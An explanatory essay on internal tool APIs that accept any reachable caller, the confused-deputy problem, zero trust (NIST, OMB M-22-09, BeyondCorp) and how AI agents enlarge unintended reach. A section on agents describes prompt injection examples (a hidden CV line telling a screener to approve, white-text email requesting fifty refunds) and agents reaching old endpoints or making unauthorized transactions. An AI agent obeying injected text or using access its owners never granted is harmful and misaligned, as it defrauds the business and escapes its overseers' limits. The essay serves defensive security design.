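# Internal tools that trust any caller who can reach them, and what AI agents change

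## Tools that accept any caller who can connect

Companies run much of their business through internal APIs, which are interfaces on a private network that let one program read another's data or have it do something, such as change a delivery address or issue a refund. Many of these interfaces never check who is calling. Their builders relied on the firewall to keep strangers out and assumed that any program that could connect was allowed to use the interface. This is *implicit authorization*, in which being able to connect counts as permission, regardless of who is calling or why. For decades the callers were ordinary programs, but they now include AI agents, programs in which a language model chooses and makes the calls that carry out a task. A *tool API*, or tool for short, is any interface through which software, including an agent, reads data or performs an action.

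### A refund that no one authorized

Suppose an online shop has a refund service at a fixed address on the company's network. The service takes an order number and an amount, and has no login. When the shop built it, the only program that called it was the screen where customer-service clerks press "refund". Later the shop installs an AI support agent on the same network to look up orders and parcels and answer customers' emails. For the lookups, the agent has a general tool that sends HTTP requests, the messages browsers and most APIs use, to whatever address the model fills in.

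A customer writes that the $80 kettle in order 1182 arrived cracked. The agent looks up the order and finds the refund service described in the company's developer notes. The model then writes a call sending "order 1182, 80 dollars" to the refund address. The program that hosts the model confirms that sending HTTP requests is among the agent's tools. The firewall checks the sending and receiving addresses and allows the connection, because its rules let machines on this network connect to one another. The refund service confirms that order 1182 exists and that the customer paid at least $80 for it, then sends a refund request to the shop's payment provider with its own secret key. The payment provider confirms that the key is genuine and returns $80 to the customer's card.

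The request passed four checks. The host program checked the type of tool, the firewall checked addresses, the refund service checked the order, and the payment provider checked the refund service's key. None of them checked whether the support agent was allowed to issue refunds. The refund may well have been right, and a clerk would probably have paid it too. But the shop's managers never decided to let the agent pay out money, and a refund for any other order in the database would have gone through the same way.

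The agent had *reachability*, the ability to open a connection to a service, regardless of the caller's credentials. *Authentication* establishes who or what is calling. NIST, the US standards agency, describes it as verifying the identity of a user, process or device. *Authorization* decides whether that caller may perform this action on this resource. One definition in NIST's glossary is "verifying that a requested action or service is approved for a specific entity".

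A login on the refund service would authenticate the agent sending a request, but it would not establish whether that agent may act for this person or on this task, as Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) point out in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*. In *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, Zhou and Zhang (2026) similarly distinguish between the tools an agent can invoke and what it is authorized to do with them.

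### Four forms of the assumption

The refund service relies on a shared *network segment*, a part of a network whose machines may all connect to one another. Cloud companies now build such networks for agents. Google Cloud documents a layout in which an agent's requests travel over a private network that gives it access to databases, other machines and the internal front ends of other services. Routing determines what the agent can reach, and firewall policies control network access, but neither determines whether a database checks who is calling it. AWS's *AGENTSEC06-BP03 Establish trust boundaries between agents*, a page of design guidance from Amazon's cloud business, lists relying on the network alone as a mistake, because any agent that reaches another agent's endpoint can then give it instructions. AWS rates the risk of leaving this unfixed as high.

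Some of these tools accept connections only from programs on the same computer. They listen on the *loopback* address (127.0.0.1, or "localhost"), which other computers cannot connect to, so a developer may reasonably think a login is unnecessary. Without one, any program running on that computer can call the tool, including the owner's scripts, the browser, an agent, and whatever the agent has downloaded and started.

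Rented cloud machines also have a fixed address, the same on every machine, where the cloud provider answers requests from any program on the host. Some responses contain temporary credentials for other systems. This form of access is therefore more serious than it looks, because a program that never had to identify itself can use those credentials to pass authentication elsewhere.

The last form is a gateway that accepts any caller and then uses its own stored credentials. The tools behind it may have excellent access control, but they check only the gateway's identity and permissions, so their logs show authorized requests from the gateway. In the kettle example, the refund service is such a gateway to the payment provider. *AI Identity* (2026) describes a milder version that does require a login, found in servers built on the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that AI applications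 use to discover and call tools. An agent logs in to the server once and can then use every tool on it, and the tools run with the server's own privileges.

### Counting the permissions left over

A little set notation makes the size of the problem visible. For a caller $c$, let $R(c)$ be the set of actions it can reach, and $A(c)$ the set of actions its owners meant it to use. Where every tool relies on implicit authorization, the caller can perform everything in $R$. Correct checks at every tool would cut this down to $R \cap A$, the actions that are both reachable and intended. The difference,

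$$R(c) \setminus A(c),$$

is permission that nobody granted.

Suppose the support agent's segment holds 12 services with 5 actions each, so that $R$ has 60 members. The shop meant the agent to use three of them: read an order, read a parcel's status, and open a ticket. The other 57 are ungranted permissions. That number also grows when a team adds a service to the segment, even if nobody changes the agent. If 40 programs share the segment and a team adds a thirteenth service with 5 actions, meant for one of those programs, the other 39 each gain 5 ungranted permissions, for a total of 195. An engineer can measure $R$ with a network scanner. $A$ is harder to measure because in most cases it exists only in design documents and in the memories of the people who built the system.

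Direct connections are only part of $R$. Some services forward calls: a scheduler that runs any request submitted to it, say, or a reporting tool that fetches any address. If $F(c)$ is the set of such forwarders that $c$ can reach, its full reach is the smallest set satisfying

$$R^*(c) = R(c) \cup \bigcup_{m \in F(c)} R^*(m).$$

Suppose one of the agent's 12 services is a scheduler that can also connect to 20 services on the finance department's segment, 4 of which the agent could already reach. The agent now reaches 28 services. If one of the 16 new ones is a reporting tool with access to 9 more, the total is 37 services and 185 actions, compared with 3 intended. The firewall between the agent and the finance department has worked as configured throughout. The agent's added reach depends largely on which requests the intermediate services will forward. A scheduler that accepts only one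 fixed kind of job adds just one action.

Forwarding also strips out information that a later check would need. Cloudflare's *The Agent Access Model* describes chains in which an agent invokes a tool that invokes another agent, which calls an API for the original human, and the record of whom the call is for can disappear along the way. A check that passed at the start of the chain does not restore it. Zhou and Zhang write that permission at one boundary does not establish permission at the next, so an agent allowed to read a document is not necessarily allowed to send it to someone.

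### Passwords, secret links and object references

Several arrangements resemble implicit authorization but differ from it in ways that affect the remedy. One is a password shared by a whole team. It is poor authentication, since the service cannot tell one member from another and an ex-employee may still know it. But somebody chose whom to give the password to, and a caller who connects without it gets an error.

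An unguessable web link comes closer. *Good Practices for Capability URLs*, from the web standards body W3C, explains that anyone who has the link has access without logging in. Such links are appealing because people can pass them on easily, but they can leak because software does not generally treat addresses as secrets. An extract from the draft, which Galindo circulated for comment, nonetheless describes these links and passwords as two broad ways to control access to material on the web. A stranger who can reach the server still needs the long random string to get access. The refund service's address, by contrast, was in the developer notes, and a program could have found it by trying addresses in order.

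Object-capability systems are the hardest to distinguish from tools that accept any caller who can connect, because holding a reference to an object is, by design, permission to use it, and no component checks the holder's identity. The difference is that a program can't make up a reference. It must create the object itself, hold the reference from the start, or receive it from another program that has it. *Capability Myths Demolished* (Miller, Yee and Shapiro, 2003) stresses a further condition. For Alice to give Bob access to Carol, she needs references to both, so access can spread only along existing references. An unguessable link lacks this second restriction, since anyone who has it can paste it anywhere. A network address lacks both restrictions, since it is a number that any program can write down.

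An object-capability system keeps $R$ close to $A$ because $R$ grows only when somebody adds to it. Such systems also have forwarders, but people build them on purpose. Alice can give Bob a forwarder to Carol instead of direct access to her, then withdraw his access by stopping the forwarder. Rajani, Garg and Rezk later proved in *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks* that conventional access control and object capabilities are fundamentally different, contrary to a common belief that they are two ways of writing the same table of permissions.

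### Hardy's compiler

The best-known argument for capabilities is an anecdote about a compiler, a program that translates source code into runnable form. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) sets it at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. The compiler was in a directory named SYSX, and a user who ran it could name a file to receive debugging output. Staff had also made the compiler record usage statistics in a file in SYSX, so they gave it a licence to write to any file in that directory. The company's billing records were also there, in a file named BILL. A user learned the name and gave it to the compiler as the file for debugging output. The operating system opened the file because the compiler had the licence, and the compiler overwrote the billing records.

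The user had no right to write to BILL, but the compiler did, and the user made use of that right by giving the compiler the file's name. A *confused deputy* is a program that someone leads to use its legitimate authority for a person who lacks that authority. Hardy traced the fault to the compiler having authority from two sources, its user and its licence, with no way to indicate which one a given write relied on.

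Hardy considered the obvious patches and found problems with each. The compiler could refuse to write to any file in SYSX, but the directory had no name yet when the programmers wrote the code, and some users might have good reason to write there. It could refuse to write to BILL, but BILL was not the only sensitive file. Tymshare added a system call for switching between the two authorities, but soon had programs that needed more than two. By Hardy's last count, the rule for opening a file contained fourteen "and"s and "or"s. A capability would have avoided the problem. The compiler would hold a reference to the statistics file, and the user would pass in a reference to the debugging file. The user could not pass in a reference to BILL without having one. For the online shop, the equivalent would be to give the agent a reference that allows a refund of up to $80 on order 1182 and cannot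 be used for any other order.

Hardy's remark about his own example applies especially well to old internal tools: "When the code was written to produce the output it was correct!" The code became wrong when staff added the licence. The refund service was likewise correct while the clerks' screen was its only caller. It became wrong when the shop installed an agent next to it, even though nobody had changed the service's code.

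Miller and colleagues named the underlying condition *ambient authority*, which they define as "authority that is exercised, but not selected, by its user". They compare it to a world of doors without keys, where each door opens automatically for anyone allowed through. The agent's position on the network gives it this kind of authority. It sent the parcel lookup and the refund from the same machine, and neither request showed which permission it relied on. Separate keys would help only if the program kept track of what each key is for. Miller and colleagues warn that a program that tries every key until a door opens can still be confused.

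This is also why a login for the agent would not be enough. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) gives the example of an employee who asks an agent to show everyone's salary. Both are properly logged in, but only the agent is allowed to read the personnel database, which it needs for administrative work. If the agent runs the query, the employee gets the salaries even though every identity in the chain is genuine. So $A$ has to depend on the person behind the task as well as on the agent, and a rule that lists only agents will be too permissive.

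### What the old arrangement had going for it

Implicit authorization saved work, so it would be unfair to blame it on carelessness. The shop had no credentials to issue, renew or lose, and no access rules to update as teams changed. There was no login server whose failure could stop it from paying refunds. One firewall covered every service behind it, including those written by people who knew nothing about security.

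More important, the leftover permissions mostly went unused. An ordinary program makes only the calls its programmers coded. Let $C(c)$ be the calls that $c$ actually makes. For the clerks' refund screen, $C$ stays inside $A$ however large $R$ grows, barring bugs, and a reviewer can confirm this by reading the source. Someone who wanted to use the rest of $R$ first had to get hostile code, or a hostile person, onto the network. That was a real danger, and it motivated *zero trust*, the design principle that network location alone never grants access. But a small company with a sound firewall and a few dozen programs could reasonably judge that checking every internal call would cost more than it saved.

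### What changes when the caller is an agent

With an agent, the source code no longer determines $C$. In conventional distributed systems, Zhou and Zhang write, the code fixes which component calls which, whereas an agent works out its calls as it runs, from text that mixes instructions with whatever it has just read. Nobody can list the support agent's calls by reading its program, because the program just sends whatever request the model writes. *Overlaying Governance* (2026) argues that rule-writing methods that assume a predefined set of states are impractical, because agents discover tools and other agents while running. Surapani and colleagues cite a count of 177,436 agent tools in public MCP repositories, created between November 2024 and February 2026, with a growing share that take actions instead of only reading.

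Agents also call interfaces that no program has used for years. If the parcel lookup is down, a model trying to answer the customer may query the warehouse database directly, or try an old administrative endpoint that a wiki page still describes. Agents have done such things in recorded incidents, and doing them takes no ill will. Developers now test for this behaviour. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the model was significantly less likely than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, to make unauthorized transactions, take excessive access or circumvent controls in simulated workplaces. This improvement in the model's behaviour leaves $R$ as large as before.

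Agents are also vulnerable to *prompt injection*, which is text in an agent's input that the model follows as if its user had written it. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, which David C wrote for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, gives the example of a job applicant who hides a line in a CV telling the screening model to approve it. Databases once had a similar weakness, in which text typed into a web form ran as a command, and programmers fixed it by sending commands and data separately. A language model can't enforce that separation, because it receives everything as one stream and predicts what comes next. David C therefore calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy" and says the possible damage includes anything an attacker could do with direct access to the agent's tools. A stranger with an email account and no connection to the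 shop's network can therefore acquire some of the agent's $R^*$. For example, the email about the kettle could include a line in white type asking for refunds on fifty other orders.

The chance that such a line would work is changing fast. In OpenAI's tests, the share of indirect injections (those planted in third-party content) that the model withstood rose from 96.23% to 99.79% with GPT-6 Astra, so failures fell from about one in 27 to about one in 480. The attacks came from GPT-Red, an automated attacker whose output OpenAI had already used to train GPT-5.6, so a human with a new idea might do better. However, Willison (2026) relays a public challenge in which people tried 6,000 times by email to get a secret out of a test agent running on Anthropic's Opus 4.6, and every attempt failed. Both results are compatible with David C's doubt that anyone will ever fully cure the problem. A failure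 rate of one in 480 may be tolerable for a shop that receives a few odd emails a year, but it won't be for one that attracts organized fraud, because each attempt costs the fraudster almost nothing and only one has to succeed.

One defence David C recommends, which came out of an exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista, is to reduce a model's privileges to those of the party whose information it is processing. While the agent reads a customer's email, it would have that customer's permissions, enough to see the customer's own orders and ask for a refund. The refund service cannot apply this rule because its requests, which contain an order number and an amount, look the same whether a clerk, the agent or a stranger's email triggered them.

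## Zero trust from the Jericho Forum to a US government order

Companies complained about trusted networks long before they had AI agents, at first largely because of cost. In the mid-2000s, security staff from Airbus, BP, ING, Qantas, Rolls-Royce and other large organizations worked together in the Jericho Forum. Their employers mostly bought security products rather than selling them, and wanted to trade and share data with partners over the public internet. In *Visioning White Paper*, Bleech (2005) described their existing security as "a series of concentric walls" around a private network. Extending that network to meet new needs was becoming too expensive.

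Bleech, then at the consultancy KPMG, found two assumptions built into the security products of the time. One was that an organization owns and controls the equipment it uses, which outsourcing had made untrue. The other was that everyone who needs access belongs to some organization, which left out people such as contractors working from home. The Forum called its alternative *de-perimeterisation*. Bleech defined it as redesigning the boundary between an organization's systems and the networks, people and companies they connect to, which is more modest than the word's suggestion of tearing down the firewall. He expected the Forum to achieve its vision in three to five years.

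The Jericho Forum summarized its position in eleven "commandments", version 1.2 of which appeared in May 2007. Boundary firewalls could stay for basic protection, but "individual systems and data will need to be capable of protecting themselves", and every device had to be able to survive on the raw internet. In the third commandment, "Assume context at your peril", the Forum warned that a security measure designed for one environment may not work in another. The online shop's refund service is an example, because it was designed only for use through the clerks' screen.

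Servers could still share a login system. *The Jericho Forum* (2005), a conference paper, describes a design in which each system defends itself against network attacks while a shared service handles authentication and authorization for all of them. NIST's later model divides the work similarly.

### Kindervag and the trusted port

The name "zero trust" came from John Kindervag, an analyst at the research firm Forrester. In *No More Chewy Centers* (Kindervag, 2010), he recalled an old saying among security staff that a network should be like an M&M, hard on the outside and soft in the middle. Firewalls came with one port labelled "trusted" and another "untrusted". Kindervag wanted companies to treat both as untrusted. He argued that they should secure access to every resource wherever the request comes from, give people only the access their jobs require, and inspect and log all traffic,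 including internal traffic.

His main example is good evidence for narrow permissions and logging, but rather weak evidence against trusted networks as such. Philip Cummings worked on the help desk of a company that supplied software to credit bureaus, and had access to its clients' passwords and subscription codes. A crime ring offered him $60 for each credit report. The thefts continued for about two years after he left the job in 2000 and affected about 30,000 people. Ford Motor Credit, a customer of the bureaus, eventually noticed the bills. The thieves would have passed a login check, because Cummings had given them a laptop set up to download the reports automatically. Cancelling the old credentials would have stopped them, and a limit on downloads or a closer look at the logs might have too.

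### What NIST wrote down in 2020

Google spent much of the following decade removing the trusted network from its offices, in a project called BeyondCorp. In August 2020, NIST published the US government's reference text, *Zero Trust Architecture* (SP 800-207; Rose, Borchert and colleagues, 2020). It defines zero trust as a set of ideas for making accurate, least-privilege access decisions on each request, on a network that the organization regards as already compromised.

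Several of NIST's seven tenets of zero trust apply directly to tool APIs. Every computing service counts as a resource, so a small refund service falls under the same rules as the payroll system. A request from inside the company's network must meet the same security requirements as one from outside. Permission to use one resource doesn't extend to another. The organization grants access under a policy that can depend on the caller's identity, the state of its machine and its recent behaviour, and enforces that policy before access begins. Callers include applications and other non-human entities as well as people, so the tenets already cover AI agents.

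The document is less clear about how often to check. Its definition refers to "per-request" decisions, but the third tenet grants access "on a per-session basis", and the caller may have been evaluated only "sometime recently". In one typical scenario, an employee's laptop requests access to a personnel application, the system approves, and an encrypted channel stays open until the work is finished or something such as a time-out closes it. That is reasonable for a person at a screen, but for the shop's support agent, one approval could cover fifty refunds. Rose and colleagues allow a policy to require fresh authorization partway through, for example when the caller tries to modify something, but they leave each organization to decide when.

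### Deciding and enforcing

Rose and colleagues split the access check into two parts. A *policy decision point* decides whether to allow a request, and a *policy enforcement point* lets it through or blocks it. In the shop, the enforcement point could be a gateway in front of the refund service. When the agent requests a refund on order 1182, the gateway checks with the decision point and forwards the request only if this caller is allowed to make it. A gateway that does this for each request is an *access proxy*. The refund service's own code can stay as it is, provided the service accepts connections only from the gateway.

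The gateway's position affects how much a caller can reach once admitted. Rose and colleagues compare the area behind an enforcement point to an airport terminal, where everyone who has passed the security checkpoint is trusted. They call this area an implicit trust zone and want it to be as small as possible. The shop's support agent could reach 60 actions on 12 services but needed only three, which we will suppose are on three different services. A single gateway around all 12 services would admit the agent for its legitimate work and leave it able to reach the 57 actions it doesn't need. A gateway for each service would cut its reach to 15 actions, 12 of them unneeded. Only a gateway that also checks the action would reduce the unneeded actions to zero, assuming that no service forwards the agent's calls to another. Rose and colleagues accept a single gateway for old systems that cannot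 work with individual ones, but warn that it may not protect each resource separately.

The split also creates a new point of failure. If the decision point fails or an attacker floods it with traffic, even authorized users can't open connections. An administrator who makes a mistake while editing the decision point's rules can disrupt the whole organization.

Rose and colleagues come closest to the problem with agents in a short passage on software that manages network security. They write that an attacker who can interact with such a program might trick it into performing a task the attacker isn't allowed to perform. This is Hardy's confused deputy, though they do not use the name. They add that programs may authenticate less strictly than people, for example with just an API key where an employee needs two proofs of identity. In 2020, they considered the authentication of these programs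 an open issue.

### Running old and new together

Rose and colleagues thought an organization with an existing network could rarely start afresh. They expected most organizations to run zero trust alongside perimeter security "for an indefinite period" while moving one business process at a time to zero trust.

The work begins with an inventory of callers, equipment and processes. If a gap in the inventory leaves the decision point without information about a legitimate caller, it will refuse that caller, and the process that depends on the caller will stop. At the shop, the missing caller might be a month-end script that someone in accounts wrote years ago. Rose and colleagues suggest moving a low-risk process with a known set of users first. A purchasing system is a better candidate than email, which everyone needs.

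The new rules can then run in *log-only mode*, which records what they would block without blocking it. Administrators compare the log with their policy and correct the policy, since few policies are complete at first. Even at this stage, Rose and colleagues would enforce a few basic rules, such as blocking callers who fail a login check or connect from addresses that attackers are known to control. Once the rules are stable, the organization enforces them all and picks the next process.

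While an organization is partway through moving to zero trust, attackers may use the processes that have not moved yet as a foothold. Rose and colleagues also surveyed the products on sale and concluded that the market was not mature enough for widespread adoption. Seventeen months later, the government ordered its agencies to adopt zero trust.

### The order of January 2022

The order was memorandum M-22-09 from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees how federal agencies spend money and run their systems. The memorandum, *Moving the U.S. Government Toward Zero Trust Cybersecurity Principles* (Young, 2022), gave agencies until September 30, 2024, the end of the 2024 fiscal year, to reach specific goals. Young, OMB's acting director, was carrying out an executive order that President Biden had issued in May 2021. Agencies had to fund the first two years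 from within their own budgets or from existing funds.

Young arranged the goals under the five "pillars" of a maturity model from CISA, the US cybersecurity agency: identity, devices, networks, applications and workloads, and data. The model also has three themes across the pillars: visibility and analytics, automation and orchestration, and governance. Four of the requirements are most relevant to internal APIs.

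| What agencies had to do | Deadline | Effect on an internal API with no login |
|---|---|---|
| Have staff log in to applications with a method that resists phishing, such as a smart card | September 2024 | Covers people, so a program calling the API never meets it |
| Use HTTPS, the encrypted form of HTTP, for all web and API traffic, including internal traffic | September 2024 | Encrypts the call, whoever makes it |
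| Plan how to isolate applications from one another, and begin to do it | Plan by March 2022, start by September 2024 | May reduce the number of programs that can connect |
| Make one internal system usable over the public internet | January 2023 | None, since the system had to be one that requires authentication |

Each agency had to pick at least one internal system with a "Moderate" rating, which means that a breach could do serious harm. Within a year, it had to let staff use all of that system from the internet without a virtual private network (an encrypted tunnel into the agency's own network). Young's reason was that working without such tunnels was a major shift for many agencies, and opening a first system would reveal the obstacles early. To open it safely, an agency needed monitoring, protection against floods of traffic, an enforced access policy and a connection to its central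 identity system, all of which a private network lets an agency put off. Young suggested practising on a system with a "Low" rating first.

The requirement follows from the memorandum's broader rule that agencies must not treat access to an application from any particular network as safer than access from the public internet. The Jericho Forum had called for a similar rule for devices in 2007. Young disagreed with Kindervag about inspecting all traffic. She warned that inspection equipment can be a weak point, and expected it to become less useful as agencies moved away from internal networks.

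### What the audits found

The published evidence on results is partial and does not give a completion rate for the whole government. GAO, which audits federal spending for Congress, reviewed the CISA programme that gives agencies tools for monitoring their networks. *Network Monitoring Program Needs Further Guidance and Actions* (2025) found that the programme had generally met OMB's expectations for supporting zero trust. But in June 2025, nine months after the deadline, CISA had still not finished important work on detecting attacks on individual machines or on tracking equipment in the cloud.

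GAO found that the Secret Service had completed a self-assessment and made progress on cloud services, but recommended that the agency move its public-facing systems to a newer internet protocol and update its zero trust plan. The Defense Department has a separate deadline of 2027. GAO reviewed 24 of the department's business IT programmes and found that four had no plan for meeting that deadline.

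MeriTalk, a news outlet that covers federal technology, described a more upbeat report from Clare Martorana, then the federal chief information officer, who also cautioned that zero trust "is not a destination". About 100 agencies were due to submit progress updates after a July 2024 memorandum, though MeriTalk noted that the updates might not become public.

The best available summary for 2026 comes from Guidehouse, a consultancy that stands to gain if agencies have more work to do. It says significant work remains under every pillar, and cites CISA, GAO and federal surveys from 2024 to 2026 that consistently found large portions of agencies at an early stage of maturity. The stated goal of OMB's *Federal Zero Trust Strategy* (2022) was only "a shared baseline of early zero trust maturity", so many agencies may be roughly where the strategy meant to put them, though later than planned.

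### A label that anyone can use

A common criticism is that "zero trust" has become a sales label, and plenty of evidence supports it. In March 2022, within about two months of the memorandum, the login company Okta published *Federal Zero Trust Strategy*, a white paper offering to help agencies "accelerate the top-priority identity actions". F5's *Action Items in OMB Memorandum M-22-09* goes through the government's list and shows where F5's products fit. In *Applying Zero Trust on Google Cloud*, Schmult, Raouda and colleagues say that zero trust is not an off-the-shelf product, then match Google's products to NIST's components. They also mistakenly credit CISA's five pillars to NIST and the president's executive order to the Defense Department, which suggests how blurred the term had become even at a company that adopted the idea early.

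Rose and colleagues had already reported in 2020 that the industry had no shared vocabulary for zero trust, which made it hard for agencies to write purchasing requirements, and that no vendor sold a complete solution. NIST later worked with 24 collaborators to build 19 example systems from commercial products, and published the results as a practice guide in 2025. Buyers can compare vendors' claims with these examples, but the guide does not make the term "zero trust" more precise. They would do better to ask what a product does with a request from a caller it has never seen.

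The more serious criticism is that the order's wording lets an agency report compliance while its internal APIs stay open. HTTPS normally authenticates only the server, so an agency could encrypt every call to a service like the shop's refund service, issue smart cards to all its staff, and still have a service that pays whoever connects. Young writes in her summary that all traffic must be encrypted and authenticated "as soon as practicable", but the network actions she lists require only encryption. Her passage on authorization is about users, and in it she mostly writes what agencies "should" do.

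The Secret Service's plan had the same weakness. Its four milestones were the self-assessment, the cloud services, better event logging and the new internet protocol. All four are useful, but an agency could complete them without giving any internal service a way to refuse a caller.

Young did call the memorandum a starting point, and an agency that followed it literally would find the open services. She told agencies to treat every application as if it were on the internet and to hire outside specialists to test their software. A competent tester who did this with the refund service will notice within minutes that it has no login. But someone has to include the service in the test, and an internal API with no user interface is easy to overlook. Agencies can also count smart cards and encrypted connections far more easily than they can count services that would reject an unauthorized program.

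### NIST turns to agents

The order dealt mainly with people and their devices. NIST has since begun work on agents, but it had made little progress by spring 2026. *AI Identity*, a survey from April 2026, lists two efforts. NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence, which also ran the 19 example builds, had published a concept paper on agent identity that names five focus areas but gives no guidance on implementing any of them. In February 2026, NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation began an AI Agent Standards Initiative. SP 800-207A, a supplement to the 2020 document, already covers identity for ordinary programs that call one another.

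Many organizations still don't give agents their own identities. *AI Identity* cites a finding that only 21.9% of organizations treat agents as having their own identities, while 45.6% run them on shared API keys. A decision point cannot apply a rule specific to the support agent if four other programs use the same key.

Separate keys would not stop a hijacked agent, which still has a valid identity, as Li, Niu and colleagues (2026) note in *Attestation is All You Need*. *AI Identity* goes further and concludes that agents need an identity infrastructure designed from first principles, because systems built for humans cannot be extended to cover them. That conclusion seems too strong for NIST's split between deciding and enforcing, which works for any caller that the decision point can identify. But the decision point lacks information about the task, and neither the 2020 document nor the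 2022 order specifies how an agency should supply it.

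## Google's removal of the trusted office network

Around 2011, Google concluded that its office network had to change. A laptop at an office desk could connect directly to internal servers, while an employee elsewhere had to open a virtual private network (VPN) first. BeyondCorp, the project to end this arrangement, is unusually well documented because the people who carried it out described it in a series of articles from 2014 to 2023. They all worked for Google, which sells products based on the design, but the last article includes a frank account of what went wrong.

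*How Google adopted BeyondCorp* (Tishbi, Goel and McWilliams, 2019) gives reasons of convenience as well as security for removing the trusted office network. Staff increasingly worked from cafés, hotels and buses, and VPNs were awkward on phones. Some contractors worked in the office but needed only a few of the tools there. Employees also regularly brought vulnerable or compromised devices inside the perimeter. Google aimed to let every employee work from any network without a VPN, and to check every request.

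### The access proxy

*BeyondCorp* (Ward and Beyer, 2014) describes what happens when an engineer opens Google's code-review tool on a company laptop. The tool's web address leads to the access proxy, and the laptop presents a certificate that identifies it. The proxy hasn't yet identified the user, so it redirects the browser to a login page, where the engineer gives a password and a second proof of identity and receives a token. The proxy then checks that the engineer belongs to the engineering group, that the laptop is a Google-managed device in good standing, and that the engineer and the laptop both have a high enough trust level. If so, it forwards the request. It makes the same checks on every request, whether the laptop is in the office or in a coffee shop.

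The checks are frequent but coarse. Cittadini, Spear and colleagues write in *BeyondCorp Part III* (2016) that the proxy might not be able to enforce a rule about which user may modify which resource, and that the application can handle such rules better. If the online shop put its refund service behind such a proxy, the proxy could confirm before each refund that the caller was a customer-service clerk on a company computer, but the refund service would still have to decide whether that clerk may refund order 1182.

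This division of work is safe only if the application refuses requests that did not come through the proxy. At Google, the proxy and the application authenticate each other over an encrypted channel. The proxy also removes the user's credential before forwarding a request, so that the application cannot reuse it. These precautions became more important as the project went on. Most services that had enforced their own access control began relying on BeyondCorp to authenticate and authorize users, according to Google (2019). If such a service also accepted connections from elsewhere, it would be as open as the shop's refund service to any caller that bypassed the proxy.

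Checking access centrally lets a company change its rules quickly. When Google learned of a flaw in plugins that came with its Chrome browser, the security team added one rule that sent out-of-date browsers to a page with update instructions. The rule took effect across the company within 30 minutes.

### Why Google built a second network

Google's engineers considered blocking direct access from the old office network to one application or server at a time. Peck, Beyer and colleagues (2017) explain in *Migrating to BeyondCorp* that this would have been hard to coordinate in the network equipment and riskier for people's work. Instead, the engineers built a second office network in its final configuration, where devices could reach the servers only through gateways that authenticated, authorized and encrypted the traffic. They left the old network's privileges unchanged and moved devices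 off it.

Moving computers to a new network is less risky than blocking direct connections to servers. Suppose the shop has 200 office computers and 50 internal servers. If it blocks direct connections to one server, it cuts off every computer that was using that server directly, including any that nobody knew about. If it moves one computer to the new network, a mistake affects one person, and an administrator can move the computer back. The shop also has only one new set of rules to test, whereas closing the servers one at a time would take the old network through 50 different configurations.

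The drawback is that the servers stay open for longer. Suppose the shop has moved 190 of its 200 computers. A server without a login still accepts connections from the other ten, and an intruder on any of them can reach as much as before. The share of computers moved measures how many starting points an attacker has lost, but the servers are no better protected until the shop removes the old network or makes them refuse direct connections.

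### Certificates and the policy server

Google began by giving each company computer a certificate. It then configured its network switches to authenticate each device before admitting it, using the 802.1x standard. A central policy server assigned each device to a network, so engineers could move a laptop from the old network to the new one by changing a policy, without reconfiguring the switch.

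A mistake in the policy server could have put thousands of people on the wrong network, so its first policy reproduced the existing assignments, including their complicated lists of exceptions. Engineers ran the server in a log-only audit mode that compared its assignments with those already in use, and put the new policy into force once the differences were few enough. The gateways' first access policy likewise copied the old rules based on network addresses, so engineers could test the system before changing anyone's permissions (Osborn, McWilliams and colleagues, 2016, *BeyondCorp*).

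Each certificate pointed to a record in a device inventory, and the certificate alone did not give access to an application. The inventory combined more than 15 data sources, and building it was a large project. The asset database might identify a laptop by its serial number, the disk-encryption system by its hard drive and the certificate authority by its certificate's fingerprint. Repair staff also swapped drives and motherboards between machines. Osborn and colleagues warn that mismatched data on a tiny fraction of devices could lock hundreds or even thousands of employees out of applications they needed.

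### The simulator on every machine

The new network would break any program that needed a direct connection to a server, so Google had to find those programs first. Engineers sampled the traffic through the company's routers and compared it with the new network's rules. This gave them a list of connections that the new network would block, which they could trace to particular users and applications. Osborn and colleagues also found services still running that had supposedly been shut down.

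Because samples can miss some traffic, Google also installed a traffic simulator on employees' computers. It applied the new network's rules to the computer's traffic while the computer stayed on the old network. In logging mode, the simulator only recorded the source and destination of each connection that the new network would refuse, while in enforcement mode it blocked those connections. An employee who had problems could switch back to logging mode, which was much quicker than getting an administrator to change the network.

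Ward and Beyer give the thresholds as they stood in 2014:

1. The simulator ran in logging mode, and engineers looked for computers on which more than 99.9% of traffic over 30 consecutive days complied with the new rules.
2. They turned on enforcement for computers where the figure was above 99.99%.
3. After 30 successful days of enforcement, the inventory recorded the result, and the policy server could assign the computer to the new network the next time it connected.

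These thresholds suit daily work better than rare tasks. If the simulator counts by connection, a computer that opens 50,000 connections in 30 days could still qualify for enforcement if the new rules forbid four of them. One of the four might be an accountant's link to a payment system. A program that runs once a quarter might not show up in the 30 days. Some of these cases would then surface during enforcement, while it was still easy to reverse.

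The method assumes that next month's traffic will resemble last month's. That is reasonable for an accountant or an ordinary program, but less so for an AI agent, whose calls can change with each task. A month in logging mode without problems would show only what the agent had needed so far. The agent might still be able to do more, and the new rules might still block its next task.

### Half the fleet in a year

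Web applications were the easiest to move. Ward and Beyer describe three stages for each one. At first, employees reached the application directly from the old network, or through a VPN from outside. Google then added a route through the access proxy for outside users and the new network, while the old network's name servers still pointed straight to the application. Finally, everyone went through the proxy. Teams configured their own applications, and the setup eventually took minutes.

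Once browser-based applications were behind the proxy, an automatic process began analysing devices and moving those that were ready, and within a year it had moved over 50% of Google's devices. That year excludes the preparation, which a migration plan would also need to include. Peck and colleagues write that 802.1x took years to deploy fully, and that several more years passed before the policy server could use trust levels from the inventory.

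Google also took away VPN access that people no longer needed. *BeyondCorp 5* (Escobedo, Beyer and colleagues, 2017) describes an automated process that checked what each person used the VPN for. If someone had gone 45 days without using it, or had used it only for things BeyondCorp supported, the system emailed them that their access would end in 30 days. It sent a reminder a week before the deadline, then revoked the access. New employees kept asking for VPNs because their previous employers had required them, until Google began explaining BeyondCorp at orientation.

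By 2017, the proxy was serving about 12 million refusal pages a day. The access rules had many layers, and even an experienced engineer might need several minutes to find the reason for a refusal. Google built a portal that replayed the request and showed the user what was missing, such as membership of a group, with a link to request it. The portal hid some details from less trusted users and devices because an attacker could also learn from them.

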